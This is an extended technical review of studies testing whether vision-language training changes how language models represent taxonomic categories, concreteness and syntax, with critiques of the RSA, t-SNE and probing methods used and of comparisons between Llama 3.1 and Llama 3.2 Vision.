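Since GQA is a common source of training data for VLMs, some might have memorised its answers. To check this, Qin and colleagues removed the scene description and gave the VLMs only the original question. Accuracy fell to 49–60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Memorisation also seems unlikely to explain the VLMs' advantages because LLaVA-1.5 trained on GQA and still scored lower than its partner, while Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo, which had the largest advantages, did not train on it.

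This control cannot rule out a benefit from practice. A VLM trained on thousands of questions about scenes may have become better at questions of this form, even if it still needs the description to answer them.

A second dataset tests whether the result extends beyond scenes. The model must decide whether a made-up property of a category also applies to a member of it, such as whether robins are daxable if all birds are daxable. The VLM did better in five of the seven pairs.

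| Text-only model | VLM | VLM trained on GQA | VLM accuracy, question only | Made-up properties, text-only model | Made-up properties, VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | LLaVA-1.5 | yes | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-v0.2-Instruct | LLaVA-NeXT | yes | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2-Instruct | LLaVA-OneVision | yes | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2 | Molmo-D | no | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct | no | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
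| Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.2 Vision | unknown | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Llama 3.2 Vision Instruct | unknown | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

VLMs generally do better than their paired language models on both datasets, but the pairs that gain most differ. LLaVA-1.5, the only VLM to do worse than its paired language model on TaxonomiGQA, has the largest gain here, while Qwen2.5-VL gains only 5 points. Adding "all" to the premise also raised accuracy considerably, particularly for Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision. Molmo's gain of 21 points is hard to attribute to images, because Molmo was instruction-tuned and its paired Qwen2 model was not.

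### Having knowledge and deploying it

Qin and colleagues consider two explanations. Vision training may have changed the model's taxonomic knowledge, its stored information about which categories contain which. Or it may have left that knowledge largely unchanged and improved its deployment, the model's ability to use the knowledge when a task requires it. For example, a model might answer correctly when asked whether robins are birds, yet fail to use that fact to answer a question about birds when given a description that mentions a robin.

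More encyclopedic text might help a model that lacks taxonomic knowledge. If the model has the knowledge but does not apply it, training on a wider range of tasks that require it might help more.

To test taxonomic knowledge by itself, they wrote a second set of questions, TAXOMPS, which asks directly about category membership, as in "Is it true that a cat is a feline?" Each of the 276 hyponym–hypernym pairs again comes with four negative samples, such as whether a cat is a vehicle, for a total of 1,380 questions. In most model pairs, the two models got similarly high scores. The exception was Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 Vision, which is odd because the VLM keeps the text model's weights.

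Similar scores are consistent with unchanged knowledge. However, high scores leave little room for improvement, and the negative samples are easy to reject. Even a model that represents the taxonomy only roughly can reject the claim that a cat is a vegetable. Harder negative samples, such as the claim that a cat is a canine, would reveal smaller changes.

### The causal inner product

The other tests of knowledge examine the model's vectors. The main one uses the causal inner product, a way of measuring angles that makes category structure visible.

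It starts from pairs of concepts that can vary freely. A model's output can be in English or French and refer to a man or a woman, in any combination, so language and gender are causally separable. An inner product is causal if it makes the directions for all such pairs perpendicular. In practice, researchers estimate it from the covariance of the unembedding vectors γ over the vocabulary. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) gives the formula for two concept directions u and v:

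⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

As *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) notes, this is the same as whitening the vectors and then taking the ordinary dot product. Park and colleagues also subtract the average vector:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

This removes the ambiguity that arises because we can replace every γ(y) with Aγ(y) without changing the model's probabilities. The replacement turns the covariance into A Cov(γ) Aᵀ, but A cancels out of the inner product, so all equivalent versions of the matrix give the same angles.

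Because of the same property, causal similarity can miss some changes between the two models in a matched pair. If vision training applied one invertible linear map to all the unembedding vectors, every causal similarity would stay the same, even though a probe built on the old vectors might fail. The measure can detect changes that affect some words differently from others.

Park and colleagues estimate a concept's vector from its words. They look for a direction along which the concept's words all have nearly the same projection, far from zero, and set the vector's length to the average projection. Pushing towards animal should not favour mammals over other animals, so the vector from animal to mammal has to be perpendicular to the animal vector:

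ℓ(animal) · (ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal)) = 0

In other words, the mammal vector is the animal vector plus a perpendicular part of its own. The simplest illustration needs four dimensions:

- animal = (1, 0, 0, 0)
- mammal = (1, 1, 0, 0)
- bird = (1, 0, 1, 0)
- dog = (1, 1, 0, 1)

The cosine is 0.82 between dog and mammal, 0.58 between dog and animal, and 0.41 between dog and bird. Concepts close in the hierarchy share more components, so their vectors are more similar. A table of pairwise cosines should therefore resemble a table of distances in WordNet, which makes the vectors suitable for RSA.

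Park and colleagues also checked that the vectors have the intended effect on Gemma-2B's output. Adding the vector from plant to animal raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average. It changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by an average of −0.06, but the standard deviation was 1.22, so for many individual pairs of words the odds changed by a factor of three or more.

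### How much of the geometry is about meaning

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports the same right angles for categories made of random objects and for untrained unembeddings. The directions for sadness and joy also seem to be at right angles, though one would expect them to be opposite.

Park replied that the plot for sadness and joy did not include an estimated vector for joy. When both vectors were estimated from the same word lists, the cosine between the sadness vector and the difference between the two vectors was 0.68, so they were far from perpendicular.

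In one of the controls they added to their own paper, Park and colleagues replaced the parent category with a random concept, and the child-minus-parent vector was no longer perpendicular to the parent. Lee and colleagues point out that this result is trivial. If mammal and a random vector r are perpendicular, then (mammal − r) · r equals minus the squared length of r, which can't be zero.

Park and colleagues also ran a more convincing control. When they shuffled the unembeddings among the words, which destroys their meaning, the child-minus-parent vector was still perpendicular to the parent vector, because every word on the mammal list is also on the animal list. To break this overlap, they estimated each concept from a separately chosen 70% of its words. The two vectors stayed perpendicular with the original unembeddings, but their cosine reached about −0.2 with the shuffled ones. This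 is a large difference, since random vectors in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions typically have cosines of around 0.02. Some of the perpendicularity therefore does seem to depend on meaning.

The reason for the hierarchy is less certain. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds a related structure in word2vec, a much simpler model that learns from which words appear near each other. In both word2vec and large language models, the main directions of variation separate broad categories first and then finer ones. On this account, the hierarchy is real but does not require exactly perpendicular concept directions. Neither does a comparison of cosines between concepts, such as RSA.

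### Similarity before and after vision training

For each pair of models, Qin and colleagues calculated the causal cosines between WordNet concepts in both models and compared the two tables of cosines using RSA. They also compared each table with WordNet, where similarity decreases with the number of steps between two concepts. They repeated this on 100 random sets of 100 concepts and averaged the results.

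A simpler test used the input embeddings, the starting vectors for each word. It subtracted the average cosine similarity between unrelated concepts from the average between concepts in a hypernym relation. The last two columns show this difference.

| Pair | RSA, VLM with text model | RSA, VLM with WordNet | RSA, text model with WordNet | Embedding gap, VLM | Embedding gap, text model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
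| Vicuna, LLaVA-1.5 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Mistral-v0.2-Instruct, LLaVA-NeXT | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2-Instruct, LLaVA-OneVision | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2, Molmo-D | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 Vision | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, Llama 3.2 Vision Instruct | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

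The correlations between the two models in each pair are all 0.95 or higher, so the ordering of similarities between concepts hardly changed. The WordNet columns alone would be much weaker evidence of this, since two similarity tables can each correlate 0.4 with WordNet without correlating with each other. The columns do show that vision training did not bring the models noticeably closer to WordNet, since the differences of 0.01 are much smaller than the standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.05.

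The embedding gap did not improve either. The only statistically significant difference was in the Qwen2.5 pair, where the VLM's embeddings separated related from unrelated concepts slightly less well than the text model's.

The two pairs with the lowest RSA, Qwen2.5 and Molmo, are also the two in which the VLM had the greatest advantage on TaxonomiGQA. Qin and colleagues mention this but consider the values high enough to call the representations fundamentally similar. Seven pairs are too few to establish a relationship, but the pattern is a reason not to treat 0.95 and 0.99 as the same result, especially since the only pair they examined in context scored 0.95.

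It is also unclear how low the RSA correlation would be for models that had diverged. Both models in a pair get their concept vectors from the same WordNet word lists, and the shuffling experiment showed that overlapping lists make parent and child similar even when the vectors carry no meaning. Some of the correlation therefore doesn't reflect what the models learned. Running the same RSA on two unrelated models, such as Vicuna and Qwen2, would have given a baseline, but the paper does not include one.

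### Why the outer matrices may move little

A larger problem is that both tests use only the matrices at the two ends of the network. These may change little in any short fine-tune, with or without images.

The probability rule for the next token shows why. In one step of plain gradient descent, the unembedding vector of a word y moves in proportion to

(1[y is the next token] − P(y | x)) λ(x)

where the bracketed term is 1 if y is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. For a word like "heron", which is seldom the next token and seldom a likely candidate, the whole expression is close to zero at almost every step. The input embedding of "heron" receives an update only when the word occurs in the input. By contrast, the attention and feed-forward matrices in the middle of the network process every token, so every example can change them. The optimisers that developers actually use rescale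 these updates, which makes the effect harder to predict. It would have been easy to measure how far each matrix had moved, but Qin and colleagues do not report this.

A high RSA at the unembedding is therefore weak evidence that the middle layers still represent "dog" as a mammal. The causal inner product can't easily be used to check those layers, because Park and colleagues state that their whitening technique works only for the final layer. It also handles only concepts whose members are single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) develops a different method for the middle layers that can also handle multi-token names, such as Babe Ruth as a baseball player. Applying such a method to matched pairs would test the stored knowledge more directly.

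### Dogs and mammals in context

The evidence for better deployment comes from vectors the models compute while reading a scene and a question. Qin and colleagues analyzed these vectors only for the Qwen2.5 pair, which had the clearest gain.

To keep the yes/no answer from influencing the vectors, they used only items where the right answer to every question is no. They also kept only items where the model got the original question right, which left 37,790 samples for the text model and 40,145 for the VLM. The comparison therefore uses somewhat different questions for each model.

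The first analysis asks whether a model answers better when it represents "dog" in the description as similar to "mammal" in the question. At each layer, they calculated

Δ = cos(hyponym, hypernym) − max cos(hyponym, negative sample)

where the maximum is over the four negative samples. They then fitted a logistic regression:

log-odds(correct) = a + βΔ

The odds ratio e^β is the factor by which the odds of a correct answer change when Δ rises by one. A value above 1 means correct answers are more likely when "dog" and "mammal" are more similar. The ratio was above 1 at most layers in both models, though it sometimes fell below 1 in the text model. It was often higher in the VLM.

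This is some evidence that the VLM's answers depend more closely on category relations, but Qin and colleagues report that the trends became substantially weaker when they used the average similarity to the negative samples instead of the maximum. The odds ratio also depends on how widely Δ varies. Unless Δ is standardised first, a model whose similarities vary half as much will have a β twice as large for the same strength of relationship.

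The second analysis uses the final-layer vector at the last position, which can draw on the whole description and question. It reduces these vectors to their first two principal components, the two perpendicular directions in which they vary most, and uses a linear classifier to try to separate questions that contain a true hypernym from those with a negative sample. According to the project page, *Vision and Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge*, the classifier's error was 0.36 for the VLM and 0.52 for the text model. This error includes points too close to the boundary as well as those on the wrong side, so 0.52 does not mean that the text model did worse than chance.

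The distinction is more prominent in the VLM, but the text model may contain it just as clearly. This test uses only two components of vectors with thousands of dimensions, so it would miss the distinction if the text model separated the two kinds of question perfectly along its third component. A linear probe on the full vectors, tested on categories left out of its training, would show whether the VLM has more information about the distinction or has only moved it into a more dominant direction.

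Greater prominence could still affect behaviour, and it fits Laubrock's finding that post-training corrected text-only models' answers mostly through the positions after a statement. But neither analysis of the Qwen2.5 pair changes a vector and measures the effect on the answer. Qin and colleagues acknowledge having no causal evidence that these representations produce the gain.

### Does looking alike help?

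If images caused the improvement, it should be largest for categories whose members look alike. Horses look much like other equines, whereas vertebrates include animals as different as fish and elephants.

Qin and colleagues measured visual similarity using Qwen2.5-VL's image encoder and photographs from THINGS, a separate collection of object images. For each hyponym–hypernym pair, they compared the hyponym's images with the average vector for images of the hypernym's members. They used this similarity to predict conditional accuracy, allowing both the baseline and the slope to differ between hypernyms.

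The average slope was 0.52 for the VLM (standard error 0.19, p < 0.01) and 0.23 for the text model (standard error 0.17, p = 0.18). The relationship was strong for visually uniform categories such as band and stick, but weak for broad ones such as animal. According to the project page, visual similarity predicts the VLM's accuracy much better than the text model's.

That conclusion requires a test of the difference between the slopes, which the paper does not report. One slope can be significant and another not without the two differing significantly from each other. The difference here is 0.29. If the two estimates were independent, its standard error would be

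√(0.19² + 0.17²) ≈ 0.25

which gives p ≈ 0.25. The estimates are probably not independent, because both models answered questions about the same concepts, and a positive correlation between them would make the difference more precise. It would take a correlation of about 0.67 to bring p down to 0.05. A single regression on both models' answers, with a term for how much the slope differs between them, would settle the matter.

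Even a significant difference would not show whether the measure of visual similarity reflects only appearance or also how closely texts associate a concept with its category. Members of a narrow category such as equine tend to look more alike than members of a broad one, but texts may also link "horse" more closely with "equine" than with "vertebrate". The text model's slope is also positive, though not significant. Adding a measure of textual similarity to the regression would help separate visual from textual effects.

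### Images or more text

The experiments support the claim that the VLMs answer these text questions better and that their word-level vectors at the input and output ends of the network stayed much the same. They don't establish that the stored knowledge is unchanged, because much of a transformer's knowledge about dogs may lie in the layers between. Probes on those layers could test this. A mammal probe trained on the text model and applied to the VLM, using short neutral sentences, would show whether the mammal direction had moved even when the input contains no scene or task.

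It is also uncertain whether the images, rather than another part of vision-language training, caused the VLMs' gain on TaxonomiGQA. Qin and colleagues point out that their VLMs saw additional text along with the images. Captions name the objects in a scene, and questions about images often use a different word for the same object, so the text alone could teach a model to connect "dog" in a description with "animal". The researchers suggest training the original language models on only the text from the vision-language data. If those models improved as much as the VLMs did, the images would not be needed to explain the gain.

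## Llama 3.2 Vision, a language model left unchanged

Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 Vision are a natural control, because Meta states that it did not change the language weights when it added vision. Any difference between the two models on plain text should therefore come from something other than a change in concept geometry. One detailed study of the pair finds large differences of this kind.

### Cross-attention between the old layers

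Llama 3.2 Vision comes in an 11-billion-parameter version built on the language model Llama 3.1 8B and a 90-billion-parameter version built on Llama 3.1 70B. The extra parameters are in an image encoder and new cross-attention layers.

Graphcore Research's *Llama 3.2 Vision*, a walk-through of the 11B model, counts 8 cross-attention layers among the model's 40 layers. The other 32 come from the text model. Counting from 0, the new layers are at positions 3, 8, 13 and so on up to 38, so three text layers come before the first. Each cross-attention layer uses the image encoder's output to compute an update for each word, then adds it to the residual stream. Unlike in LLaVA, the image vectors never join the sequence of words.

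According to *Llama 3.2* (2024), Meta's announcement of the models, the company trained these layers on pairs of images and texts. Meta updated the image encoder at the same time but "intentionally did not update the language-model parameters". It wanted to keep the text abilities intact so that developers could replace Llama 3.1 with the VLM.

This statement concerns adapter training, which produces the base model. The instruct version then goes through several rounds of fine-tuning, and the announcement does not specify which weights they changed. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on the model family, describes one round, preference training, as training the vision adapters. Meta also froze the text layers of the reward model that scored candidate answers, because this generally made the scores more accurate. Both details are consistent with the language model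 staying frozen during fine-tuning too.

### Same text, same vectors

Suppose both models receive "the dog slept" and no image. They look up the same starting vectors. The first text layer has the same weights in both, so it adds the same update and produces the same result. This continues until the VLM reaches a cross-attention layer, which the software skips because there is no image:

with an image: new vector = old vector + update from the image

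without an image: new vector = old vector

The next text layer therefore receives the same input in both models, and so does every later one, so the final vectors and word probabilities are also identical. A transferred probe must give the same scores on both models, CKA must be 1, and the Procrustes distance must be 0.

The argument requires the same weights, the same tokens and no active cross-attention layers. A different chat template would change the tokens, and even a blank image would activate the cross-attention layers. Rounding can also cause tiny differences if the hardware adds numbers in a different order. These differences might occasionally change a very close answer, but they should not change accuracy by several points.

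Qin and colleagues found an RSA correlation of 0.99 for both of their Llama pairs, which serve as the control. Identical unembeddings should give 1, apart from rounding and any random choices in estimating the concept vectors. Three pairs with fine-tuned language weights, including Vicuna with LLaVA-1.5, also scored 0.99. If the Llama weights really are unchanged, a score of 0.99 can't be distinguished from no change. Molmo (0.96) and Qwen2.5-VL (0.95) scored lower than the control, which is better evidence of a small but real change.

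### Apples and justice

*Grounded Concreteness* (Roy, Wang and MacLellan, 2026) used the same models to study the effect of learning from images. It compared Llama 3.1 with Llama 3.2 Vision at both sizes, using only text prompts. Because each VLM shares a language backbone with its partner, the paper treats the comparison as an ablation, an experiment that removes one factor (here, vision training) to see what it contributes.

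The study examined concreteness, the degree to which we can perceive what a word refers to. "Apple" is concrete and "justice" is abstract. People tend to process concrete words more easily, and one influential explanation is that we store them with sensory as well as verbal information. If vision training gives a model something like this sensory information, it should help most with concrete words.

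The measure of concreteness comes from human ratings of about 40,000 English words on a scale from 1 to 5. A question's concreteness is the average rating of its words. Names missing from the list count as 5, and missing function words such as articles count as 0.

Across seven question-answering benchmarks, the smaller VLM answered 77.5% of questions correctly and its text-only counterpart 68.0%. In the larger pair, the VLM scored 85.5% and the text-only model 78.8%. The gap tended to be larger for more concrete questions. Roy and colleagues conclude that visual grounding improves how models process text, especially text about things we can perceive. They found related patterns in the models' vectors, attention and word ratings, and argue that these and the accuracy results support one another.

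The results for individual benchmarks suggest another explanation:

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 11B Vision | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.2 90B Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 86.5% | 89.2% | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 65.7% | 78.4% | 89.1% | 91.6% |
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 76.2% | 82.0% | 85.0% | 90.3% |
| WinoGrande (resolving references) | 52.4% | 63.3% | 69.9% | 78.9% |
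| CommonsenseQA (general common sense) | 61.5% | 71.6% | 76.2% | 77.2% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 35.3% | 71.9% | 54.0% | 74.5% |
| SIQA (social common sense) | 64.4% | 71.2% | 65.1% | 78.7% |

Llama 3.1 8B scored 35.3% on PIQA, where guessing between the two options would give about 50%. A lack of physical knowledge alone would not explain a score below chance, so the model probably often gave answers that did not fit the expected format. The prompt may have contributed, since it asks for "just the option letter (A, B, C, D) or number". PIQA accounts for only 8% of the questions but 31% of the smaller VLM's extra correct answers.

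A formatting problem on PIQA could also produce the trend with concreteness. Roy and colleagues pooled the questions from all the benchmarks before sorting them by concreteness, and PIQA is about handling physical objects. If its questions are mostly in the concrete groups, the formatting problem would look like an advantage on concrete language. Measuring the trend within each benchmark would distinguish a formatting problem from a real advantage. In the larger pair, the gain was 13.6 points on SIQA, which is about social situations, and 0.8 on ARC-Easy. One wouldn't expect this if the benefit came mainly from perceptible things.

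### Distances on a t-SNE map

The evidence about concept geometry comes from the last layer. Roy and colleagues averaged each word's vectors over its occurrences and grouped the words by human rating, rounded to a whole number from 1 to 5. They then reduced the vectors to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method for plotting high-dimensional data, and measured each group's dispersion as the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between its words.

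For the most concrete words, dispersion was 0.76 in the smaller text model and 0.66 in its VLM. In the larger pair, it was 0.87 in the text model and 0.77 in the VLM. Roy and colleagues take this to mean that visual grounding draws the vectors for perceptible things into a more coherent region.

Cosine distances on a t-SNE map are a poor guide to the original space. t-SNE converts the distances between words into probabilities pᵢⱼ that are high for close neighbours, and it does the same on the map to get qᵢⱼ. It then moves the points to minimise

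Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

The map probabilities depend only on the distances between points, so sliding the whole map sideways leaves it equally good. But cosine distances also depend on where the origin is. Two words at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have a cosine distance of 2, the maximum. If we slide the map 10 units to the right, they move to (11, 0) and (9, 0), and their cosine distance falls to 0, although they are still 2 units apart.

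Common t-SNE software keeps the map roughly centred on the origin. Cosine distance then measures whether a group lies on one side of the centre, and it ignores how compact the group is. If we draw an arrow of length 1 from the centre towards each word and call the length of the average arrow R, the dispersion of a large group is approximately

dispersion = 1 − R²

Dispersion is near 1 when words surround the centre, even if they form a small, tight cluster, and near 0 when they form a long streak pointing away from it. The fall from 0.76 to 0.66 means that R rose from about 0.49 to 0.58, so the concrete words lay somewhat more to one side of the VLM's map.

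t-SNE also adjusts its idea of a close neighbour to the density around each point, which makes dense and sparse clusters look more alike on the map than they are. Its result can depend on the random starting positions as well. Roy and colleagues report one value per model and level, without repeated runs to show how much the values vary.

They do measure dispersion in the original space for the smaller pair, in an appendix, and state that the finding holds there too. Their numbers support only part of it:

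| Human concreteness | t-SNE, text model | t-SNE, VLM | Drop | Original space, text model | Original space, VLM | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most abstract) | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| 5 (most concrete) | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.07 |

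Dispersion is lower in the VLM at every level of concreteness. In both spaces the drop is largest for the most abstract words, although Roy and colleagues describe it as largest for the most concrete ones. In the original space, the drop shrinks steadily as words become more concrete, the opposite of what the grounding explanation predicts.

The average vectors of the levels are also closer together in the VLM, by about a third. So words became more similar both within levels and between them. Adding the same vector to every word could cause this without moving any word relative to another, as in the earlier example where shifting four words made "dog" and "table" look alike.

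The appendix also gives silhouette scores, which compare a word's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a score near 0 means the groups overlap. Every score in both models is between −0.05 and 0.08, so concreteness levels barely form clusters in either. The score for the most concrete words is slightly higher in the text model (0.078) than in the vision model (0.065).

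The two models also seem to have received different words. Each model's word counts add up to 8,000, but the counts differ at every level. At level 5, for example, the text model has 1,370 words and the VLM has 1,388. A word's human rating does not depend on the model, so the same 8,000 words would have given the same counts. A slightly different sample could hardly lower dispersion by 0.1 across thousands of words, but it means the comparison was not strictly matched.

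### Attention and word ratings

If abstract words depend more on context, a model might spread its attention over more words when it processes them. Roy and colleagues measured this spread with entropy:

H = −Σ aⱼ log aⱼ

aⱼ is the share of attention that goes to word j. Entropy is 0 if all the attention goes to one word and log 8 if it is divided equally among eight. The correlation between entropy and concreteness, calculated at each layer and then averaged, was −0.12 for the smaller text model and −0.16 for its VLM, and −0.02 for the larger text model and −0.10 for its VLM. More concrete words therefore tended to have more focused attention, and this tendency was stronger in the VLMs.

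A paired test over the layers gave p < 0.001 at both sizes. The test treats the layers as independent observations, but each layer's output depends on the layers before it. Any difference in the prompts or words would shift many layers in the same direction, so the p-value overstates the strength of the evidence.

Roy and colleagues repeated the attention analysis on Qwen2 and Qwen2-VL. They call this a successful replication in their limitations section but a negative result in the appendix that reports it. The correlations are slightly positive in both models, with no significant gap between them. Roy and colleagues suggest that Qwen's mix of Chinese and English training data is responsible. Vision training updated Qwen2-VL's language weights, so it could have changed how the model processes plain text. Yet the effect appeared only in the Llama pairs, where it should have been impossible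 because the language weights were left unchanged.

In the last experiment, the instruct versions of the larger models rated how concrete each word in a question was. Roy and colleagues compared each word's ratings with human ratings using symmetric KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match. The VLM's ratings were slightly closer to the human ones, with an average divergence of 9.4 against 10.1 for the text model. Its agreement with people also improved more clearly for concrete words, with a slope of −1.81 (p < 0.001), while the text model's slope of −1.05 was not significant.

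The difference of 0.76 between these slopes is uncertain. Each regression seems to use eight points, which implies a standard error of about 0.7 for the difference if the estimates are independent. The rating scales may also not match. The prompt specified ratings from 1 to 7 and gave "apple" a score of 6.2 as an example, whereas the human scale ends at 5. The paper does not mention a conversion. Without one, a model could rank words by concreteness exactly as people do and still have a large divergence.

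### Where the difference could come from

None of these objections explains why the two models gave different results. If Meta's description is right and the inputs were the same, Llama 3.2 11B Vision should have scored 35.3% on PIQA, as Llama 3.1 8B did.

One possible explanation is that the cross-attention layers were active. The paper does not describe how the software handled them. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the models' attention results already differ before the first cross-attention layer, which comes after layer 2. In the smaller pair, the correlation between concreteness and entropy is −0.20 for both models at layer 0, but at layer 1 it is −0.32 for the text model and −0.28 for the VLM.

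The models may have received different inputs. The paper gives the wording of the prompts but not the exact checkpoints or token sequences, and the word counts show that one analysis used different words for each model. An extra token at the start of every prompt, for example, could change both the attention and the answers.

The language weights may also differ, even if Meta never trained them on images. In a discussion on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the user aaditya reported testing the base and instruct versions of the 11B model on nine medical datasets and twice getting scores that were identical to the last decimal place. A Meta representative suggested using the chat template for the instruct model. The user accepted that the evaluation could be at fault, and the discussion ended without an explanation for the identical scores.

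If the result is correct, the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2 Vision probably contain the same language weights. At least one of them must then differ from the Llama 3.1 model it is supposed to match, because the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 have different weights. If the base VLM contains the instruct model's language weights, Meta's statement could still be true, since vision training would not have changed them. But Roy and colleagues would have compared an untuned text model with a VLM trained to follow instructions. Their poster describes both pairs as "non-instruct", so this mismatch would affect everything except the word ratings.

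This is speculation, but it fits the results fairly well. Instruction tuning teaches models to answer in the requested form, which could explain the jump on PIQA. Qin and colleagues' questions about made-up properties show a similar contrast. The base VLM scored 0.68 and its text-only partner 0.50, while the instruct models scored 0.50 and 0.51. But the two VLMs would then have the same language weights, so a difference in prompts would have to explain why one scored 0.68 and the other 0.50.

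Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the weights. The 11B instruct model has the same layer names and shapes as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct once its cross-attention layers and eight extra embedding rows are removed. Any ordinary fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B would also match, so this does not show that the weights are equal.

In *Llama 3.3 90B Vision merged*, gghfez asserts that the text layers of the larger 90B instruct model are identical to those of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, but does not show a comparison. The developer also replaced these layers with those of a later model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and reports that the result works as expected. If so, different language weights can work in the same place, and a working combination is not evidence that the original text layers were identical to those of Llama 3.1.

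To test whether the text weights are unchanged, one can subtract each Llama 3.1 matrix from the corresponding matrix in Llama 3.2 Vision's text layers and check that every entry is zero. The base VLM should be compared with both the base and the instruct versions of Llama 3.1, at both sizes. If the weights match, both models can be given exactly the same tokens, with no image, to find the first layer where their vectors differ. A difference before the first cross-attention layer would suggest that the software is the cause. If the vectors are the same at every layer, the gap that Roy and colleagues measured must come from the prompts, the choice of words or the scoring.

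## Syntax and word meaning under standard linguistic probes

Grammar is a useful contrast to categories and concreteness. Photographs can help a model learn which animals look alike, but they contain almost no information about whether "the dogs near the cat" takes "sleep" or "sleeps". If vision training changes how a model represents grammar, the cause is probably the extra training, including the captions, rather than the pictures.

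### Trees, roles and minimal pairs

The simplest grammatical probe labels each word's part of speech, as in Hewitt and Liang's work on ELMo. Other probes test for relations between words. In "the dog that chased the cat slept", "cat" is next to "slept", but it was the dog that slept. Linguists draw these relations as a tree that links "slept" to "dog", "dog" to "chased" and "chased" to "cat". "Dog" is one link from "slept", and "cat" is three.

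Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for such trees in the vectors of ELMo and BERT. Their structural probe learns a matrix B that makes the squared distance between two words match the number of links between them:

distance(u, v) = ‖B(h_u − h_v)‖²

Here h_u and h_v are the two words' vectors, and ‖ ‖ is ordinary length. A second version learns a matrix B so that the squared length ‖Bh_u‖² matches the word's depth, which is the number of links between it and the top of the tree.

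Squared distances work because they can equal the number of links between words in a tree if every link has its own perpendicular direction. With "slept" at (0, 0, 0), "dog" at (1, 0, 0), "chased" at (1, 1, 0) and "cat" at (1, 1, 1), the squared distance from "slept" to "cat" is 3, the number of links between them, and every other pair also matches. The dog, mammal and animal vectors had the same arrangement, with one perpendicular component for each step down the hierarchy.

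For a matched pair, if vision training adds the same vector to every word's representation, a transferred distance probe gives the same distances as before because the shift cancels in h_u − h_v. A rotation can still change those distances.

Edge probing covers more kinds of information. *What do you learn from context?* (2019) introduced it as a set of tasks in which a classifier predicts a label from the vectors for one or two marked stretches of text. It might label a name as a person or a place, or label "the carrots" as the thing being pureed in "the carrots are then pureed". The classifier has no access to the other words, so any information about them must already be in the marked words' vectors.

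Minimal pairs test a model's behaviour without using a probe. The benchmark BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, such as "the dogs sleep" and "the dogs sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

### BERT with captions and BERT with pictures

Qin and colleagues suggested training the original language model on only the text from the vision-language data. Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2021) had already run a similar control in *Does Vision-and-Language Pretraining Improve Lexical Grounding?*, using earlier models that extend BERT and mostly fill in missing words instead of writing answers.

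One of these models, VisualBERT, starts from BERT's weights and trains on photographs with captions. Yun and colleagues trained a text-only version from the same weights on the same captions. They then froze all the models and ran ten edge-probing tasks on plain text, scored by F1, a measure of accuracy out of 100.

| Task | BERT | Captions only | Captions and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 96.5 | 95.4 | 96.1 |
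| Phrase type | 86.8 | 86.2 | 86.2 |
| Grammatical relation | 95.2 | 94.2 | 94.6 |
| Entity type | 96.0 | 94.6 | 95.2 |
| Semantic role | 90.1 | 89.0 | 89.6 |
| Same person or thing (general text) | 95.9 | 94.9 | 95.1 |
| Same person or thing (Winograd puzzles) | 57.9 | 57.6 | 58.1 |
| Role properties, such as awareness (set 1) | 83.7 | 82.3 | 82.2 |
| Role properties (set 2) | 82.8 | 82.4 | 82.4 |
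| Relation, such as object and destination | 76.3 | 74.4 | 74.8 |

VisualBERT scored an average of 0.7 points lower than BERT, but training on captions alone lowered the average by 1.0 points. Adding images therefore, if anything, reduced the loss by about a third. Without the caption-only comparison, the loss could be mistaken for an effect of the images. Yun and colleagues attribute it to the difference between captions and the news and web text in the tests.

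The researchers don't consider the gain from images meaningful. Differences in training could also explain a few tenths of a point, because they downloaded VisualBERT but trained the caption-only version themselves, in a single run. Their second model, VideoBERT, learned from scratch from about 300,000 cooking videos with transcribed speech. It scored 1.2 points higher on phrase type than a version trained on the transcripts alone, and differed by less than 0.6 points on the other tasks they highlight for sentence meaning.

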